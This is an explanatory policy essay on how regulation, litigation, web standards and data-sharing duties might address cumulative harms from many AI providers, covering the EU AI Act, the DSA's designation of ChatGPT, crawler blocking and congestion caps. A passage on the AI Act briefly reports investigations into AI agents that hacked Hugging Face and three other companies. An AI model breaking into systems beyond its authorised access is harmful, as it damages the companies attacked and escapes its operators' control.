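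The European Union's AI Act covers large-scale effects under the term "systemic risk". Its definition, which Uuk and colleagues quote in full, requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

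An explanatory passage in the Act adds that systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and lists harm to democratic processes as an example. A political lean in one very widely used model could therefore qualify as a systemic risk. But each provider has to assess its own models, so ten providers could each find their own effect tolerable without anyone calculating the combined effect.

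The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, sets out how providers can comply with the EU AI Act. Providers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which it describes as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. That would cover a hidden instruction to argue for a policy, but probably not a slight, unintended lean, because such a lean isn't strategic. Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release through sources such as user feedback, incident reports and outside evaluators. Like other provider records, this monitoring would not show the total harm across companies.

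Smuha criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act because it assessed each system's risk in isolation and left out the cumulative effects of widespread use. The later rules on systemic risk address part of this criticism by taking reach into account.

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. By early December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations would concern agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A reviewer would reject any one of these intrusions on its own,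 so the cases may clarify the Commission's powers but not how it will treat aggregate harm.

### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. They have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' mental well-being.

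The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine on 31 August 2026, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot in the group (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering the part that retrieves web pages but not the part that converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the question unsettled and point out that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which might include the chat function. On Stan's reading, a slanted answer about rent control would fall under the duty if ChatGPT searched the web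 for it, but not if the model answered from its training.

The designation also lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and lets other researchers use whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A researcher with data from several services could begin to estimate their combined effect, though only for designated services.

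*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that many lawful design decisions can together influence a population in ways that nobody can trace to one company or violation. The Board sees a gap between the AI Act, which bans manipulation that causes significant harm, and the Digital Services Act, which requires large services to assess their risks. Neither law specifies how much cumulative influence should lead a regulator to act when all the content is legal.

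The board compares this with European chemicals law, which began with rules for single substances and later had to address people's exposure to many chemicals at once. The comparison is helpful, but toxicologists can measure a dose in blood or water, while regulators have no such measure for the combined influence of several chatbots. The board does not propose a threshold.

### Joining many small claims

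A class action lets many people with similar claims sue together. Suppose AI traffic costs each of 10,000 small websites $3,600 a year, and a lawsuit would cost $500,000. No single site would sue, but together they lose $36 million a year.

A shared model can make a joint case easier. If every copy behaves the same way, a court can examine that behaviour once for all the claimants. But if the model adapts its replies to each user, the court may refuse to hear the claims together because the claimants were treated too differently.

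Statistics can also prove a loss to a group when nobody can say which members suffered it. For example, if a screening model unfairly rejects 5% more applicants from one group, some of the rejected applicants from that group would have been rejected anyway. A class action could compensate the group as a whole if the court accepts statistical proof, which many courts hesitate to do.

When there are several defendants, claimants have to show how much each one contributed. California's Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in a 1980 case about DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it while pregnant. The daughters often couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. By analogy, each of the ten AI companies might pay a tenth of the museum's losses. However, DES was a dangerous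 product, while a page request is normally lawful, so the museum would first have to show that the companies did something wrong.

Many companies' terms of use also prevent American customers from joining class actions. Those terms could stop the chatbot's users from joining one, but they don't bind a museum that never signed up. A class action is also of little use against a small shift in opinion, because a voter whose view has moved slightly has no financial loss to recover.

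### Shared technical rules for the web

Websites can refuse or charge automated visitors without waiting for a court to act, provided they can recognise them. A robots.txt file can't verify who is visiting or enforce its rules. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reviews several attempts to improve on it.

Web Bot Auth lets a website identify which AI company's agent sent a request, even if the agent keeps changing its network address. The company publishes a cryptographic key, its agent signs each request with a matching secret key, and the website checks the signature. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026. The museum could use these signatures to count each company's requests and give every company an equal share of its spare capacity.

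Since July 2025 Cloudflare has been testing a scheme called Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site allow a crawler, block it, or demand a stated price. In July 2026 it began testing payment to publishers when their content appears in an AI answer, rather than for each crawl. That may reward good journalism better, but it doesn't suit an overloaded site, because a fetch uses the same server time whether or not the answer draws on the page.

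Cloudflare also announced that, for websites joining its network from 15 September 2026, it will by default block training crawlers and agents from pages that carry advertising. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, so one company's default can affect a large share of new sites. A museum with no advertising would have to switch on the blocking itself.

Chowdhury proposes a file, terms.txt, in which any site could list its conditions and prices for each purpose, and software that enforces them on the site's server. In his tests, the checks added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request. He acknowledges that a signature proves who declared a purpose but not that the declaration is true, and that no such scheme can force a scraper to sign. A site can require signatures for its most expensive pages, but this also shuts out honest visitors whose software doesn't support signing.

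Some sites depend too heavily on Google to block its crawler. Google uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products, and Chowdhury cites Cloudflare data in which Google supplies about 88% of sites' referral visits. A publisher that blocked the crawler to keep its articles out of AI answers would also risk losing most of those visits.

### News publishers that blocked AI crawlers

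Blocking other companies' crawlers may have a downside too. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) studies 30 large newspaper websites, most of which changed robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers at different times from mid-2023. It uses difference-in-differences to compare each site that blocked crawlers with sites that had not yet done so or never did. The paper ends its analysis in May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, and repeats it with two other sources of traffic data.

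| Source of traffic data | Change in weekly visits within six weeks of blocking | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to 0.7% |
| Comscore, which records people's browsing | −6.3% | −13.9% to 2.1% |

A site that blocks bots will record fewer bot visits, but the Comscore figure suggests that human visits fell as well. However, the interval includes zero, and another statistical method gave a smaller estimate of about 2%.

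Traffic had not been falling faster at these sites before they blocked, and randomly chosen blocking dates did not produce similar drops. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 made no other changes to the file around that time. But only six sites never blocked, so the comparison group became small. In an extended follow-up, the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

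Zhao and Berman prefer the explanation that chatbots less often mentioned the newspapers that had blocked crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is hard to accept in full because many of the crawlers were collecting text for future models, and blocking those would hardly have changed a chatbot's answers within six weeks.

The result also doesn't show what would happen if every newspaper blocked at once. If a chatbot that can't read one newspaper cites a competitor instead, the comparison counts the competitor's gain as part of the first newspaper's loss. If they all block, none of them gains this way. A shared default could therefore harm each publisher less than being the only one to block, although readers might get worse answers.

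### A cap, a charge or a duty to share data

A cap on the total suits harm that rises steeply near a known limit, as congestion does. The museum could limit AI companies to a combined 50 requests a second. With the 40 requests from humans, the site would receive 90 a second, and the mean delay would be a tenth of a second. Each of the ten companies could send five requests a second, or about 4.5 if an eleventh joined. A fixed limit of five per company would not protect the site, because twelve companies and the human visitors would together use all its capacity.

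A charge per action suits costs that rise steadily with the number of actions, such as hosting bills. If each fetch costs the museum a hundredth of a cent, a fee of that size covers the bill however many companies send requests, and gives each company a reason to reuse stored pages. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a regulator doesn't know how much it will cost companies to cut back, a charge may leave the total number of actions too high. This does little damage if harm rises steadily, but a great deal if it rises steeply.

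A cap is simpler than a fee, which would have to change from minute to minute to prevent congestion. If a visitor's time is worth $20 an hour, one more request costs other visitors about a hundredth of a cent in waiting time at a load of 50 and about 55 cents at a load of 99.

A charge can also protect people's time if it mainly discourages careless requests. An open-source project could ask for a small deposit with each security report and refund it if the report was made with reasonable care. A flat fee would be a bad way to reduce the flood of claims in German social courts, because it would deter poor people with valid claims.

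For influence on opinion, a duty to share data is more useful than a cap or a charge, because the main difficulty is that nobody knows the providers' combined influence. A cap would require a safe limit on the number of answers about a topic such as rent control, and no such limit exists. A charge would discourage people from asking about politics.

Suppose ten chatbots each reach five million adults, 2% of whom ask about rent control, and each answer shifts the reader's support by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. If readers' support is spread evenly along the scale, each chatbot changes about 200 votes. Together they change about 2,000 votes if all ten lean the same way, but the effects cancel if five lean each way. No company can tell from its own records which is happening.

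Each company could report how many people asked and how far its answers leaned, measured on a common scale, without handing over any conversations. The same duty could cover the loss of variety in research, with companies reporting how often their models recommend each method. An independent agency should choose the test questions and change them regularly, since a company could otherwise correct only the answers it expects the agency to check. The agency would still need an experiment to measure how much a given lean changes readers' views, but one experiment could cover all ten companies.
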